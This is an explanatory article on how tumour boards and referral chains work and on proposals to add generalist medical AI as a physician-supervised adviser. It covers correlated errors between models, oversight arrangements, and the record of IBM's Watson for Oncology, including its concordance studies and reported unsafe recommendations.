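# Generalist medical AI in tumour boards and referral chains: designs that keep a physician in the loop

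## How tumour boards and referral chains decide, and where a model could enter

A tumour board is a regular meeting, usually weekly, at which cancer specialists from several disciplines review a list of patients and agree on a treatment recommendation for each. British hospitals, which introduced these meetings in 1995, call them multidisciplinary team meetings. Patients reach the board through a referral chain, in which a first-contact provider, most often a family doctor, handles the cases they can and refers the rest to people with more training or better equipment.

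Generalist medical AI models can answer questions across many diseases and kinds of data. This makes them hard to approve, because regulators test medical software against one fixed job. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* (Derraz, Breda and colleagues, 2024) suggests a limited role for them, as an adviser to the tumour board or low in the referral chain, with physicians making the decisions. How much that would add depends on how boards and referral chains work today and where they fall short.

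### One patient's path

Ruth, an invented patient, is a 66-year-old dressmaker in a country where family doctors control access to hospital specialists. She has been tired for two months and her bowel habits have changed. Her family doctor has known her for fifteen years and knows about her heart trouble, the pills she quietly stops taking and how she earns her living, which nobody further up the chain will know without asking. A blood test shows anaemia and a stool test finds blood. The doctor now has to decide only whether to refer her, and is accountable for that decision. If the doctor puts the tiredness down to overwork and sends Ruth home, no one else will look at the case, at least for a while.

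Ruth's doctor refers her to a gastroenterologist, who passes a camera through her colon, finds a growth and takes a tissue sample. A pathologist examines the sample and reports cancer. A radiologist reads a CT scan and reports clear lungs but a small spot in the liver. The information is now scattered across specialists, and the pathologist and radiologist, who are each responsible for a report, have not met Ruth. The gastroenterologist hands her over to a colorectal surgeon, who examines her, takes charge of her care and adds her to the list for the next board.

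Ruth needs the meeting because of the spot in her liver. If the cancer has spread there, she may need chemotherapy before any operation, but if the spot is a harmless cyst, the surgeon can remove the tumour within weeks. At the board, the radiologist compares the new scan with one from four years ago, which shows the same spot at the same size. The members agree on surgery and will decide on chemotherapy after the pathologist has examined the lymph nodes.

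The board's decision is a recommendation, made without Ruth in the room. *The costs of avoidable injury from childhood cancer*, which discusses negligence claims in the British health service, treats the group decision as protection for the team only if the core members were present, since missing expertise leaves the decision open to challenge. The members share responsibility at the meeting, but one named person, the surgeon, must still talk to Ruth and obtain her informed consent to the operation the board specified.

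After the operation the pathologist finds cancer in two lymph nodes, and the board recommends chemotherapy with two drugs. Ruth sews for a living, which her family doctor could have told the board, and she turns down one of the drugs because it can leave her fingertips numb.

### What a board adds, and where it fails

The old scan of Ruth's liver is a fair example of what boards do well. *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance* (Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues, 2026) reviews 85 original studies from 16 countries. In the studies that counted changes, discussion altered the treatment plan in 10.6% (a lung cancer board) to 72.2% of cases. In the study with the highest figure, plans changed mainly because radiologists had looked at the scans again. Another study found more changes when the presenting physician had less than 15 years of experience.

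The range is too wide for any single number to mean much. A "change" can be an extra scan or a cancelled operation, and a changed plan is not always a better one. Schweiger and colleagues left survival studies out of their review and describe the benefit of boards to patients as insufficiently evaluated. These limits matter for anyone who wants to treat a board's decisions as the correct answers for a computer model.

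Time is the most obvious problem. Observers for Cancer Research UK's *Improving the effectiveness of multidisciplinary team meetings in cancer services* watched 624 patient discussions. On average, each lasted two minutes and three team members contributed, according to Purushotham (2017) in *Multidisciplinary team meetings in cancer care need to change*. Soukup, Lamb and colleagues (2022), in *Cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, filmed 30 meetings of three English teams. The colorectal team, the kind that would discuss Ruth, covered about 20 patients an hour. Its discussions averaged three minutes and ranged from 12 seconds to 14 minutes. *Multi-disciplinary team meetings for lung cancer in Norway and Denmark* reports longer discussions, at about five minutes a case, though the observers saw only 69 cases.

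Twelve seconds may be enough for a case that nobody disputes. Problems arise when the time per case depends on the length of the list rather than the difficulty of the case. Soukup, in *A multicentre cross sectional observational study of cancer multidisciplinary teams*, found that teams had significantly less time left in the second half of a meeting. The cases there were also simpler, which suggests that chairs put some of the harder cases first.

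Tumour boards also sometimes lack the information or people they need. In the English recordings, a radiology or pathology result was not ready in 123 of 818 discussions. A core member whom the team needed for the decision was absent in 107, and nobody present had seen the patient in 40. The colorectal team was affected most, with some logistical problem in 160 of its 185 discussions. The recordings covered only three teams, and such problems were weakly linked to the observers' scores for the quality of information. For administrative problems, the correlation was −0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

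The harm is easier to see in delays. *The Oesophageal Cancer Multidisciplinary Team* cites a 2011 review which found that boards reached a definitive plan at the first discussion in only 47.6–73% of cases. With the radiologist away, Ruth would probably have waited another week for someone to look at her old scan.

Some information never comes up. One study in the review by Schweiger and colleagues found that presenters mentioned other illnesses in half of the cases and non-medical matters in fewer than a tenth. In another, surgeons took 47% of the speaking time, while nurse specialists and coordinators, who often know the patient best, had between 1% and 4%. In cases that ended with a decision, Swiss observers in *Team functioning across different tumour types* scored the account of the patient's history at 4.8 out of 5 and the account of the patient's views at 1.6.

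A German study by Hahlweg and colleagues, which Schweiger and colleagues also cover, suggested that missing psychosocial details made no significant difference to the board's final treatment decision. But a board that would make the same recommendation with or without those details can still be wrong about what the patient will accept. In the studies that followed up on recommendations, hospitals carried out between 64% and 96% of them. In the most recent of these studies, the patient's preference was the most common reason for departing from the plan, as it was when Ruth refused the second drug.

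These meetings are expensive. *The Oesophageal Cancer Multidisciplinary Team* estimates that each hour of meeting takes a radiologist about two hours to prepare and a histopathologist 2.4 hours. A Swedish study put the cost at €212 per case discussed, 84% of it for physicians' time. A British study found a mean cost of about £133 per patient, with teams ranging from £32 to £313. In September 2025, three British medical colleges called for a "radical overhaul" of the meetings (Dean, 2025, *Cancer MDT meetings need 'radical overhaul', medical organisations say*).

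### What a referral chain is for

Specialists are scarce, and most people with fatigue do not have cancer. A referral chain settles easy cases at its lower levels, where care is cheap and close to home, and sends risky or puzzling ones up to people who see such cases every week. Some clinicians would like tumour boards to work more like this. The remedies that Schweiger and colleagues collect include settling simple cases beforehand and keeping the meeting for complex ones, which would make the board the top level of the chain instead of a stop for every patient.

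A referral chain depends on the people at the bottom recognising what they cannot handle. Referring too many patients is easy to notice because the clinics fill up and the specialists complain, but failing to refer someone is much harder to notice because the specialists never see those patients.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the first step matters. Suppose family doctors refer 90 of every 100 patients who have bowel cancer, the hospital clinic correctly identifies 95% of those referred, and 98% of those identified get onto the right board's list. Then about 84 of the 100 (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98) reach the board on this attempt. Ten of the other 16 were not referred by their family doctor, so improving the board would not help them.

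The referring doctor is responsible for when the patient is referred and what the letter contains. Whoever accepts the patient is then responsible for the next decision, often with little more than the letter to go on. In 55 of the discussions that Soukup and colleagues analysed, the request form, referral or outside report lacked detail that the team needed.

### Narrow and generalist models

Most medical AI in use today is narrow, meaning its developers built and tested it for one defined task. Software that marks possible polyps on the screen during Ruth's colonoscopy would be an example. It takes one kind of image and produces one kind of mark, so a tester can run it on recordings where the answer is known and count the errors.

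The term "generalist medical AI" comes from Moor, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence*. They started from foundation models, which developers train on very large and varied collections of data and can then put to many uses. Much of that training needs no human labelling, because the model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts. Three capabilities were to set the medical version apart:

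- A user can give it a new task by describing the task in ordinary language, with no retraining.
- It can take in and produce any mix of data types, so that Ruth's CT scan, blood results and referral letter could all go into one question.
- It represents medical knowledge in a form that lets it reason through problems it has not met before and explain its answers in medical terms.

Moor and colleagues were describing something that did not yet exist. At the time, the models that showed some medical reasoning handled only text and did not reliably produce true statements. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a recent review, still calls the goal ambitious but points to early models that handle clinical text, images and genomic data together. A large language model, which produces text in reply to a written prompt, has the first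 capability but lacks the second if it reads only text, so "generalist" is partly a matter of degree.

A generalist model's breadth also makes it hard to test. Moor told Stanford University (2023) that future devices might do "maybe a thousand tasks", including some their developers had not anticipated. Nobody can write tests for those tasks in advance. *Beyond Benchmarks* compares the problem to hiring a junior doctor with excellent examination results. The practice still has to find out whether the candidate is safe with patients, usually by letting them work under supervision.

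### In the loop, on the loop, in control

With a physician in the loop, no model output affects a patient's care until a physician has reviewed it and decided what to do. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, define the arrangement similarly for health staff generally. The definition doesn't specify how careful the review must be, which matters at a meeting with three minutes per patient.

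With a physician on the loop, the system acts first and people check afterwards, or step in when a case meets criteria they set beforehand. For instance, software might book Ruth's colonoscopy directly from the stool test, and a gastroenterologist might review the week's bookings on Friday.

A physician in control decides whether, when and how to use the system, and oversees its operation as a whole. *Let Me Take Over* notes that guidelines from an expert group advising the European Union call this "human in command". Authors rank the three arrangements differently, which causes some confusion. *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM*, a study of personnel management, ranks "in command" highest and "in the loop" lowest, whereas in clinical writing "in the loop" is usually the strictest arrangement.

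The disagreement mostly goes away if "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe what happens to a single patient's case, while "in control" describes who governs the system. A hospital can be in control of software that acts on Ruth's results without a physician looking at them. That control would help her somewhat if the software had been failing for months and someone switched it off, but it would not catch a mistake in her case that afternoon.

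### Five places on Ruth's path

A narrow tool's task determines where it is used in care, but a generalist model could in principle be used at any of the following points, so the hospital or health service has to choose one.

- Preparing the case. Between the colonoscopy and the board, software could collect Ruth's reports, drugs and earlier scans and fill in the board's form. Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023), in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, sketch such a workflow inside the hospital's information system. It would help with reports that exist but that nobody has found. It would do nothing about a pathology result that is not ready, or about Ruth's sewing if nobody ever wrote that down. Physicians stay in the loop, although a summary that omits her heart trouble gives them no obvious reason to go looking for it.
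- Advising the board. In the same sketch the program also suggests treatments and cites guidelines or studies in support, and the physicians then decide. This is clinical decision support, meaning software that gives recommendations about a particular patient. It would be most tempting when the oncologist is away, which is also when the board is least able to check it.
- Taking the first history. Before Ruth sees her family doctor, a model could ask about her symptoms, follow up on her answers and pass on a summary with possible causes. The doctor still examines her and decides about the referral, but starts from the model's account of what she said.
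- Checking a front-line clinician. Here the doctor or nurse decides first, and the model reads the notes and raises an alert if, say, it finds anaemia and a changed bowel habit with no referral. This is aimed at the missed referral, the error that specialists further up cannot see. The clinician remains free to dismiss the alert.
- Deciding alone. A model could tell Ruth that she needs a colonoscopy and book it, or tell her that she does not need one. At most a physician is on the loop. If the booking is unnecessary, the gastroenterologist will find out during the examination. If the reassurance is wrong, someone has to go back through the patients whom the model sent home, or wait for Ruth to get worse.

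## A 2024 proposal: a seat at the board or a low place in the referral chain

The proposal takes up two sentences of a table in a long article by Derraz and colleagues, published in *npj Precision Oncology* in January 2024. The article is mainly about cancer treatments that software helps to tailor to one person, such as immune cells that a laboratory re-engineers to attack a particular patient's tumour. Regulators approve a treatment when its benefits outweigh its risks across a population, but that average is of little use in judging a treatment made for one patient.

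AI advice runs into the same difficulty. On one reading of the current rules, a developer has to show a favourable balance for every subgroup of patients, every purpose and every disease that the software covers. Nobody could do that for a generalist model. Derraz and colleagues therefore look for safe ways to use advice that has imperfect evidence behind it, and they mention three possible roles:

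- The advice could have "a lower position in a carefully designed clinical referral cascade", with risky decisions going up to very experienced oncologists.
- A tumour board could receive the model's output as information.
- The advice could have a seat on the board, as long as people still do the thinking and make the final decision.

Keeping a physician in the loop is more restrictive than letting a model act alone, but less restrictive than the rules as the authors describe them. With a physician present, a model can be used in care earlier than its evidence would otherwise allow.

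### What the roles involve

If Ruth's board received a model's output as information, her surgeon might open the discussion by presenting the model's suggestion to operate first. The article does not explain how giving the model a seat would differ. Perhaps the model would answer questions during the discussion, for instance after the radiologist had found the old scan of her liver. It could not be a member in the ordinary sense, because members share responsibility for the recommendation, which a model cannot do.

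With the model low in the referral chain, the proposal would send decisions in risky situations up to experienced oncologists, but someone first has to recognise that a situation is risky. If the model does this, it in effect decides alone which cases not to refer, and no physician sees them.

For the referral chain, the article cites *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence* (Morrell, Shachar and Weiss, 2022), which compares medical AI to nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training. Some US states let nurse practitioners diagnose and prescribe on their own. Others require a written agreement with a collaborating physician, or put them under a physician's direction. Morrell and colleagues would sort AI products in the same way. If a product diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics, a collaborative protocol might have a physician review every tenth prescription,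 or every prescription for a child. A supervisory protocol requires a physician to review every diagnosis and prescription before it takes effect.

In this scheme the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, would choose the level of oversight based on how serious the condition is, how good the evidence is and how well the test data match the intended patients. Products that diagnose or treat critical conditions would always need a supervisory protocol. This rule would presumably cover most cancer treatment.

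The comparison with a nurse practitioner fits a generalist model badly in one respect. A nurse practitioner is certified for a field of practice, while an AI product in this scheme may perform only the functions that the FDA has authorised, in the populations it has authorised them for. The supervising physician can switch functions off but cannot add any. The scheme therefore starts from a list of approved functions, and a generalist model needs a special role because it has no such list. Shachar and three colleagues published an article on licensing AI in November 2025, according to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

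Derraz and colleagues cite two works for the board seat, but neither proposes one. In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) argue that regulators should assess the whole arrangement of people and software, because the same tool can do well in one hospital and badly in another. Like *Beyond Benchmarks*, the paper compares the software to a new member of staff, whom a hospital keeps assessing after hiring.

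Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, use tumour boards as an analogy for a specialist panel that hears appeals against an AI system's decisions. They would have the system decide first and a person step in only if someone affected asks for a review, which is close to the opposite of keeping a physician in the loop. They argue that having a person check every output uses up scarce expertise and can make the decisions worse.

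Appeals make most sense when patients know that a decision has gone against them, as with a low place on a transplant list, one of Cohen and colleagues' examples. If a model had told Ruth that she was tired from overwork, she might well have been relieved and would have had no reason to appeal.

### The case against leaving the physician out

Derraz and colleagues never set out a single argument against generalist decision support without a physician. The pieces are scattered through the article and some of the steps are missing. Put together, the argument would go roughly like this:

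1. A generalist model accepts a nearly unlimited range of inputs and can produce a nearly unlimited range of outputs.
2. It can invent content, such as a trial result that does not exist.
3. It has no fixed purpose for anyone to test it against.
4. Whether its advice will do an individual patient more good than harm is far from certain.
5. Testing before use therefore cannot establish that its advice will be safe for the next patient.
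6. When testing cannot establish this, someone competent has to judge each piece of advice before it affects the patient.
7. Physicians can do this well enough to justify the time it takes.

It would follow that a generalist model should advise physicians and not act without them.

The authors state outright that such models are difficult to validate because they invent data and have a near-infinite range of inputs and outputs. The point about purpose combines two of their claims, that approval depends on a purpose specified in advance and that models with a broad scope are hard to verify as fixed products. They raise the uncertainty about individual patients while discussing personalised treatments, then extend it to AI advice. Everything from step 5 onwards is a reconstruction, including the conclusion, which is stronger than anything the authors claim. They allow that some dosing software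 might work with no professional in the loop.

Better models would do most to weaken the premise about invented content. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) describes a test built from language models' medical mistakes. Three versions of GPT-5 did best overall, with at least 39% of answers correct, while GPT-4o and Mistral Large scored 15% or less. Because the questions were chosen because models had got them wrong, the scores don't show how often models err in ordinary use, but they suggest that newer models avoid some of the old mistakes. Progress was uneven, and the best score on urgency and triage, which is roughly the job of a model low in the referral chain, was three out of nine.

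A model's safety also depends on the information it is given. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), 34 models answered 200 radiology questions, and supplying clean evidence with the questions cut the average rate of high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%.

Fewer errors do not automatically make the physicians' check unnecessary or easier. If a board discusses 20 patients an hour and the model is wrong in one case in ten, members would see two bad recommendations an hour and would probably stay suspicious. If the model were wrong in one case in 1,000, they would see one bad recommendation every 50 hours. Experiments with physicians are needed to find out whether they would still check carefully when errors are that rare.

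The range of inputs and outputs will not shrink as models improve, and will probably grow. A wide range is not a defect in itself, since patients can bring a family doctor almost any complaint and examiners test doctors on only a sample of them. With software, however, good results on a sample may not carry over to other cases. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospital where it was developed but failed at other hospitals, because it had learned to rely on features of the first hospital's surroundings. A generalist model could have many such weaknesses in places where nobody has thought to look. Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026), in *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, add that a generative model can answer the same question differently each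 time, so even a correct answer in a test does not guarantee a correct one in the clinic.

A hospital could limit the model to one job and test it on that. To be 95% confident that the model makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one case in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 representative cases in a row without one, because 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. A board that discusses 40 patients a week would collect them in 75 weeks, which is slow but feasible. For a model with the thousand tasks that Moor imagined, the total would be three million cases if every task needed its own test. Related tasks might share a test, though nobody can say in advance how many. Once a hospital has tested the model for one purpose and confined it to that purpose, the model is a narrow tool and the argument above no longer applies to it.

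No improvement in the model would remove uncertainty about the individual patient. Ruth has one operation, and if she does well, nobody will know whether chemotherapy first would have been better. Derraz and colleagues mention N-of-1 trials, in which researchers measure benefit and side effects in a single patient. These could help with a drug that the patient can stop and restart, but not with surgery to remove part of the colon. But the board faces the same uncertainty when it decides without software, so this uncertainty alone cannot justify a rule that restricts models but not physicians.

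That relies heavily on step 7, the claim that physicians can tell good advice from bad in the time they have.

### More layers, and a second model

Derraz and colleagues also propose other safeguards, including layered oversight, in which qualified people examine a system during development, before a hospital introduces it, while it is running and afterwards. They would divide these duties among different levels of the health system and different professions, according to the risk. Their proposal draws partly on the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill that stalled in Congress and would have required health systems to assess the effects of their algorithms before and after introducing them.

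The layers are useful because some errors are invisible in a single case. Ruth's surgeon may notice that a recommendation ignores her heart trouble, but has little chance of noticing that the model recommends slightly too little treatment for women over 65. That pattern would only show up when someone compared several hundred recommendations. Cohen and colleagues describe a real hospital algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for need and so assigned too few resources to Black patients. Each layer needs staff, and Derraz and colleagues warn that without adequate resources the layers could cause administrative overload.

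Their other safeguard is to require at least two fully independent AI systems, so that the physician can compare both recommendations with their own view. They admit that this looks inefficient but note that in most areas of medicine more than one company is already building such a system.

Suppose that two models are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of cases. If they are wrong on exactly the same patients, both are wrong in 10%, and the second model doesn't improve accuracy, though it may increase confidence in the results. Derraz and colleagues write that systems that share training data and methods would probably share weaknesses, so regulators could require two systems that differ in these respects.

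Using models from different suppliers may not be enough to prevent shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to agree when both were wrong, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

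These were general exam questions rather than cancer cases, and the study's measure differs slightly from the overlap in the example. Kim and colleagues looked at what happens when two models are both wrong, not how often they are both wrong. Both matter to a physician, because two models that are wrong in different ways at least disagree visibly. The table shows both for 1,000 patients, with each model wrong on 100 of them. The 60% figure is only an illustration here, since a treatment recommendation is not a multiple-choice question.

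| Overlap of errors | Both models wrong | Only one model wrong | Both wrong with the same answer | Visible disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 10 | 180 | 6 | 184 |
| Second model wrong in half of the first model's errors | 50 | 100 | 30 | 120 |
| Errors on exactly the same patients | 100 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

The independent pair is the safest but the most troublesome to use. It produces 184 disagreements, or nearly four an hour at a board that discusses 20 patients an hour. Each disagreement means that at least one model is wrong, but the members can't tell from it which one. As the overlap grows, disagreements become rarer and the meeting runs more smoothly, but the number of patients for whom both models give the same bad advice rises tenfold. A hospital could easily mistake the drop in disagreements for an improvement. To check, it would have to run both models on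 cases where it already knew the right answer, and past board decisions are not always right.

The radiology test gives some idea of how much models' errors overlap in medicine. On 15 of its 200 questions, more than half of the 34 models made a high-risk error, and on one question all 34 answered wrongly. If the models erred independently at an average rate of 12%, that would practically never happen. The questions that individual models got wrong also tended to be the ones on which strong models failed together, so a user who took agreement as a sign of safety would have been most reassured in some of the worst cases.

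Two models can also fail together because they receive the same incomplete information, even if their developers built them differently. If Ruth's referral letter leaves out her heart trouble, both will recommend a treatment for a patient with a healthy heart. The board would probably make the same mistake, because its members have the same letter.

The arithmetic for two models applies equally to a physician and a model. A physician adds most when the two make errors on different patients. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives some reasons to expect that they will. Physicians report more major errors when they are burnt out or tired, while a model's accuracy can shift when the same clinical facts appear in a different order. But a model trained on physicians' writing may have picked up the habits of thought that mislead them. Both can fix on a first impression, for example, though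 not necessarily in the same cases. Finding out how much their errors overlap requires measuring both on the same patients.

Derraz and colleagues suggest that paired systems might even be used with no professional in the loop, for example in an app that adjusts a patient's drug dose from real-time data. Agreement between the systems would be the only check, so someone would have to decide in advance whether the app keeps the old dose, picks the lower one or calls the clinic when they disagree. Freyer and colleagues discuss a related idea, "agentic oversight", in which one language model supervises another. Kim and colleagues' results are discouraging here too. When they used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

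### A physician, or more evidence?

The legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II thinks regulators rely too much on the physician. As The Regulatory Review summarises his argument, most clinicians lack the time and expertise to evaluate medical AI, especially in poorly funded clinics. In the short term, he would give them clear and limited duties. In the longer term, he wants developers to test their systems with minimal oversight by clinicians, since the systems have to work where medical expertise is scarce. He also wants experts to audit random samples once the systems are in use. On this view, weak evidence is a reason to get better evidence, because asking a busy surgeon to make up for it doesn't solve the problem.

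Adding a physician also creates a new combination that needs testing. Gerke and colleagues give the example of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, whose use US public insurers encouraged financially in the early 2000s. A later study found that physicians did no better with the software than without it, and in some ways did worse, because of how they used it. A regulator who knows how accurate a model and physicians are separately still does not know how accurate they will be together. Gerke and colleagues conclude that a more autonomous system may be more predictable. They also point out that a physician's formal power to overrule a system can be absent in practice, for instance if an insurer pays only for what the system recommends.

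These points count against treating the physician as a substitute for evidence, but they do not show that a hospital should do without a physician while the evidence is being gathered. Morrell and colleagues argue that physician oversight should decrease as the evidence improves, so a supervisory protocol could be one stage that a product passes through. Freyer and colleagues describe the stages as tests on existing data, simulation, supervised use, and finally a gradual introduction with more autonomy at each step. Stephen Gilbert was the last author of both their paper and the 2024 article.

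They write that oversight should increase with capability, yet in their account the physician moves further away as the systems get broader. Narrow tools keep a physician in the loop, broad ones usually shift to a physician on the loop, and a system that coordinates a whole intensive care unit might operate beyond human oversight altogether. This is partly because they expect a coordinating system to need considerable autonomy to be useful. These are still plans, and they found no broad system approved for intensive care. As of May 2025, they counted only two medical devices based on large language models approved anywhere in the EU, the UK or the US.

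Derraz and colleagues want a physician to have the last word, but they also worry about the drawbacks of waiting for evidence. They accept that some uses call for precaution, but they describe it as "a brake on development" and want precautionary rules to meet the same standards of evidence and balance as the products. They find it odd that, under the traditional rules, a physician may look up a treatment with an ordinary search engine, which is not regulated as a medical device, while software designed to give the same physician more suitable information is heavily regulated. Derraz and colleagues would prefer to exempt some decision support from device rules if developers and hospitals publish data on how it performs in real use.

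The harm from waiting depends on numbers that are mostly missing. In the invented referral chain that Ruth passed through, family doctors failed to refer ten of every 100 patients with bowel cancer. If a model reading the notes would catch three of those ten, then each year without it, three patients in 100 miss a timely referral. But if doctors were also reassured when the model flagged nothing, and so failed to refer two patients they would otherwise have referred, the net gain would be only one. A hospital could estimate the first number safely by running the model in the background, with its output hidden from doctors. It cannot estimate the second number that way, because that number depends on how doctors respond to the output.

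## Watson for Oncology: the first commercial adviser to tumour boards

Hospitals had tried software as an adviser years before Derraz and colleagues suggested that role for generalist models. From 2015, IBM sold them Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients and left the decision to physicians. Oehring and colleagues describe older programs that advised boards, such as OncoDoc in France and MATE in Britain. These mostly stayed near where they were built, but Watson spread much further. IBM counted more than 30 hospitals in December 2016 and 230 by the summer of 2018, when Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) reported more than 84,000 patients.

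### How IBM built and trained it

IBM's Watson won the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The following year, IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center (MSK), a leading cancer hospital in New York, agreed that MSK's doctors would train the system to help treat cancer.

In 2017, an investigation by the health news site STAT, also published in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that Watson's recommendations came from MSK's doctors, who decided what the system should recommend for patients with particular characteristics. Watson then searched the literature for studies to show beside the recommendation. IBM's publicity emphasised how much text Watson had processed, which was nearly 15 million pages of medical text by the end of 2015, according to *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role*.

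The reporters sat in on a training session about bladder cancer with three MSK oncologists and five IBM engineers. The group discussed what to recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and the group turned to more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The doctors had to label each option green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended), and the radiation oncologist pointed out that they often had no trial to go by. A physician who later saw a green label could not tell from the colour whether it was based on a large trial or on a discussion like this one.

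At Manipal Hospitals in India, physicians clicked an "Ask Watson" button in the electronic record. The system then analysed more than 100 patient attributes and returned its colour-coded options, according to The Hospitalist. At hospitals that had not linked Watson to their records, staff typed the information in. This took a nurse at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida about 90 minutes a week. IBM charged between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products the hospital bought. The lowest fee was roughly the average cost of a tumour board discussion in Britain.

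Hospitals gave Watson very different amounts of influence. When STAT visited Jupiter, Watson recommended the chemotherapy regimen that oncologists had already chosen for a 73-year-old patient with lung cancer. One of them said the accompanying articles gave him more confidence, but that he had learned nothing new. At Gil Medical Center in South Korea, the patient sat in a room with five doctors and a large screen showing Watson's output. The head of the programme there said this made it harder for senior doctors to insist on their own preferences, because juniors could point to the survival figures on the screen.

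### Agreement with the board at Manipal

Most research on Watson measured concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched the physicians'. In the best-known study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2018) ran 638 breast cancer cases through Watson in 2016. The tumour board at Manipal's cancer centre in Bengaluru had discussed these cases between 2014 and 2016. The researchers counted a match if the board's choice was among Watson's "recommended" or "for consideration" options, and reported 93% concordance.

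In *Journal Review*, Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, challenges that number (Coiera, 2018). He points out that the first comparison gave only 73%. Because treatments had changed since 2014, the board then reconsidered only the cases in which it had disagreed with Watson, without seeing Watson's answers. Concordance therefore could not fall. About 466 cases matched at first. If a second look had turned one in ten of those into disagreements, the final figure would have been about 86%.

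Coiera also objected to counting the "for consideration" options, since a long enough list will contain almost any sensible treatment. In the first comparison, the board's choice matched Watson's recommended treatment in 46% of cases. Two senior oncology trainees had read each record and entered the relevant facts by hand, so some of the agreement may be due to their work. The study also left out four rarer types of breast cancer that Watson had not been trained on.

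Concordance was lower in most of the older age groups than in patients under 45. Coiera suggests that physicians were allowing for other illnesses and for what patients of that age could tolerate. This matters for patients like Ruth, who is 66 and has heart trouble.

Results from other hospitals varied widely. In the studies that Oehring and colleagues reviewed, concordance for colorectal cancer ranged from 48.9% to 91%. One study of breast cancer found 77% concordance for treatment after surgery but 27.5% for metastatic disease. OncoDoc and MATE, which worked from guidelines or ranked options, matched boards on breast cancer in about 93% of cases, as often as Watson did in Bengaluru.

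### The 136 changed decisions

A second Manipal study examined what happens when board members see Watson's advice. This is more useful to know than whether they already agree with Watson, because a board gains little from advice that matches its own decision. *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, a 2019 conference abstract by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, covered patients with breast, lung, colon or rectal cancer whom the board discussed between 2016 and 2018. The board first made its decision, then saw Watson's recommendations with the supporting evidence and could change its decision.

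The board changed its decision in 136 cases, or 13.6%. Its members attributed 55% of these changes to newer treatments that Watson had evidence for, 30% to a better personalised alternative, and the remaining 15% to new insights from patients' genetic and other characteristics or from clinical experience. IBM's chief medical officer for oncology said in Fierce Healthcare's *IBM Watson Health touts recent studies showing AI improves how physicians treat* that the board had found the information "so compelling" that it changed its decisions.

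Having the board decide first was a good choice, because it shows what the members would have done without Watson. But the study had no comparison group that reviewed the same cases again without Watson's advice, and boards can change many decisions on a second review without it. In the earlier breast cancer study, roughly 128 of 172 disagreements became agreements after the board reconsidered them without seeing Watson's output. Much of that change was probably due to new treatments, since up to two years had passed.

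The study also relied on the board's own view of whether its new decision was better, and didn't track whether patients lived longer or had fewer side effects. A newer drug may help, or it may add only a few weeks of life and cost the family its savings. Researchers could have tested whether Watson helped patients by randomly assigning cases to be reconsidered with Watson or with an ordinary literature search, then following both groups.

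The numbers in the abstract are also hard to reconcile. It gives an overall concordance of 92%, but the figures for the four cancers, weighted by their numbers of patients, average about 90%. By either figure, Watson disagreed with the board in no more than about 100 cases, fewer than the 136 in which the board changed its decision. The abstract does not include enough detail to explain this, but perhaps some changes were from an orange option to a green one, which would count as agreement both before and after, or perhaps the researchers measured concordance after the changes.

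A large Chinese study of breast cancer, which Oehring and colleagues also cover, found that physicians changed only 5% of their decisions after seeing Watson's options. The right rate of change is unknown. The fee is wasted if a board never changes a decision, but frequent changes may mean that the board is accepting bad advice.

### The internal documents

In July 2018, STAT obtained slides that Andrew Norden, IBM Watson Health's deputy health chief, had presented inside the company the summer before. Norden had also co-written the Manipal breast cancer paper. According to STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), customers and IBM's own medical specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations".

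In one example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label carries a warning of fatal haemorrhage and an instruction not to give the drug to patients who are bleeding seriously. MSK replied that it believed the recommendation was made during testing and involved no real patient. The documents did not mention any patient coming to harm.

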